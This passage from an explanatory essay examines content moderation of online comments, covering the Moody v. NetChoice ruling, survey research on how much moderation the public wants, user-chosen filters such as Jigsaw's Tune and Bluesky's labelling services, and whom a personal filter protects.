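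Maria's case lies in between. "Only a moron would fix it like that" doesn't harm her standing as a citizen, though a hundred such comments that mention her sex might. The case for hiding a single insult is that it would spare her distress and keep her in the conversation.

### The platform's own speech

A platform can also claim that choosing what to publish is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, as Facebook does in its main feed. A state may not override those choices just to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

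Automation weakens this argument. *Machine Manipulation* calls the use of AI on social media "a significant departure from all prior editorial practices". An editor reads a letter before rejecting it, but a platform's software may hide a comment that nobody at the company ever reads. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what counts as hateful. The majority left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and three justices considered its remarks about feeds unnecessary to the decision.

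People arguably express a choice when they write a moderation rule, even if software applies it. This argument applies better to a filter that follows a detailed written policy than to one that acts on a general estimate of toxicity. It applies best to a perfect filter, because every removal would be what the people who wrote the rule intended.

A platform can have the right to filter comments and still filter them unwisely. The right mainly affects what critics can do about it. If American governments can't force a platform to carry the cyclist's comment, people who dislike its rule have to persuade the company or go elsewhere. Going elsewhere is easy when there are many sites with different rules, but hard when everyone in town uses the same one. Llansó and colleagues worry about the loss of pluralism when a huge platform applies one set of restrictions to everybody.

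### How much moderation people want

Companies on both sides of this argument say that they are giving users what they want. Pradel and colleagues tested this in two sets of experiments, with 5,130 and 3,734 American adults. Each participant saw a social media post. Some posts criticised a group or one of its members without toxic language, and others added an insult, an intolerant remark or a threat of violence. Participants then said whether the platform should leave the post alone, label it, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend its author.

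In the first set, insults and intolerant remarks each raised support for some kind of action by about 19 percentage points compared with the non-toxic criticism, and threats raised it by 42 points. Removal was unpopular for anything short of a threat. Only about 11% wanted to remove an uncivil post aimed at LGBTQ people, and about the same share an intolerant one. When the post threatened violence against LGBTQ people, about 25% chose removal and another 27% chose suspension.

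Support for action depended heavily on the target. Averaged over all versions, 58% wanted some action when the target was LGBTQ, 36% when it was a religious Christian truck driver, and 21% when it was a billionaire. A platform that followed these preferences would protect people according to how much sympathy they attract, which is hard to reconcile with equal standing. In the second set of experiments, where the targets were Democrats or Republicans, people did not demand much more action when the victim belonged to their own party.

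The Munich survey, which shares several researchers with these experiments, seems to conflict with their results. Across the ten countries, 79% of people thought platforms should remove incitement to violence, and only 17% thought users should be allowed to post offensive content to criticise certain groups. Even in the United States, 63% favoured removing incitement, although 29% would allow the offensive criticism.

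Part of the difference comes from the questions. Nearly everyone dislikes incitement, but incitement is much more serious than an insult such as "gutless idiot". People may also support a general principle against offensive content but not mind a particular example. When Theocharis and colleagues asked people in the same survey to weigh free speech against harm on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers indicating more support for protection, the averages ranged from 37 in Sweden to 56 in South Africa, with the United States at 42. Opinions also varied widely within each country.

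Pradel and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Americans overall, and Democrats wanted more moderation, so the country as a whole may want even less than they did. But most participants were judging attacks on somebody else, and a person who gets ten insults a day might answer differently. These results don't establish what a platform ought to do, since protection for unpopular speech would be pointless if a majority could withdraw it. They do undercut any claim that the public is demanding the deletion of rude comments. Labels and reduced visibility are closer to what people choose, and many would rather the platform did nothing.

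### Letting people choose their own filter

If people want such different things, perhaps each person should choose which comments to see. In 2019 Jigsaw released Tune, an experimental browser extension with a dial for setting how much toxicity to see in comments on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. A reader could then hide the insults in a thread while a neighbour still saw them. The cyclist's comment would remain available to the official and anyone else willing to read it.

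The social network Bluesky has taken the idea further by letting independent groups run labelling services since 2024. These services attach labels such as "rude" or "intolerant" to posts and accounts. Users choose which services to subscribe to and whether to hide posts with a given label, cover them with a warning or show them as usual. A cycling club could run a service that labels insults but leaves swearing alone, and a Muslim organisation could label calls for exclusion that a toxicity score would miss. Bluesky still enforces its own basic rules for everyone who uses its app. Llansó and colleagues had recommended a similar approach in 2020, with minimal default restrictions, more user controls and the option of applying a third party's rules.

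This arrangement answers several of the objections to a civility rule. Nobody has to find one definition of rudeness for a whole country, the author keeps an audience, and people who choose not to listen don't prevent others from listening. It also creates new work, because somebody has to label the posts, often without pay, and users have to find the services and judge which are good.

Most people won't change a moderation setting, so the default determines what they see. On Nextdoor, members used the switch that revealed hidden comments less than 1% of the time. At that rate, a comment hidden by default loses almost as many readers as a deleted one. A platform can therefore offer a choice and still control nearly everything people see. The choice gives people real freedom only if the default is mild or they have to choose a setting when they join.

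Research on whether users want personal moderation settings is mixed. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (2023), Jhaver and Zhang surveyed 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. Strong supporters of free expression were more inclined to prefer personal settings, while people who believed such content had bad effects on others were more inclined to want the platform to act for everyone. Personal settings cannot address the second group's concern, because each setting changes only what its owner sees.

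### Whom a personal filter protects

Suppose a stranger comments on Maria's video that she stole the repair method from a colleague and is too stupid to have invented it. A filter would hide the comment from different people depending on who set the filter.

| Who sets the filter | Who no longer sees the comment | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, for her own view only | Maria | Her viewers read the accusation, and she doesn't know that she needs to answer it |
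| Individual viewers | Those who chose the filter | Maria still sees it, and so do the other viewers |
| Maria, for her whole channel | Everyone except the author and perhaps the author's friends | She can hide fair criticism in the same way |
| A community | Its members, while they are on its pages | Members who want another rule must persuade the moderators or leave |
| The platform | Everyone | Nobody can make the comment anywhere on the site |

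A filter that hides the comment only from Maria spares her the distress of reading it. If distress is the only harm, as it may be with "Only a moron would fix it like that", the filter is enough, and it barely limits the author's expression. It does not protect her reputation, and it may make the damage worse by keeping her from replying.

Creators have reason to care about both their emotional safety and their public image. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes a survey in which creators imagined receiving about 100 comments, including about ten from strangers that belittled some aspect of their identity. The researchers asked how each possible response would affect the creator's emotional safety, their public image and the promotion of their content by recommendation algorithms. A private filter can help with emotional safety, but it doesn't protect the creator's public image because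 other people still see the comments.

If Waldron is right that hateful comments harm a group by showing everyone that its members can't count on equal treatment, hiding the comments only from those members doesn't remove the harm. The people most likely to act on the comments are also the least likely to filter them out. The resident who wants to bar Muslims from council meetings might even prefer that supporters see the proposal and Muslims don't.

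Filtering comments for a whole channel protects Maria better because it also hides the accusation from her audience, but it lets her control what other people read. That seems acceptable on a channel about bicycles, where her critics can make their own videos. It is less acceptable on the page of the official who closed the bike lane, because the official could use the same setting to hide every complaint from cyclists about the accidents, however polite.

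Threats are the clearest case against relying on the target's own filter. If someone posts Maria's address and suggests that people visit her, a filter that hides the comment only from her deprives her of the warning and leaves the address visible to everyone else. The comment needs to be hidden from everyone except her.
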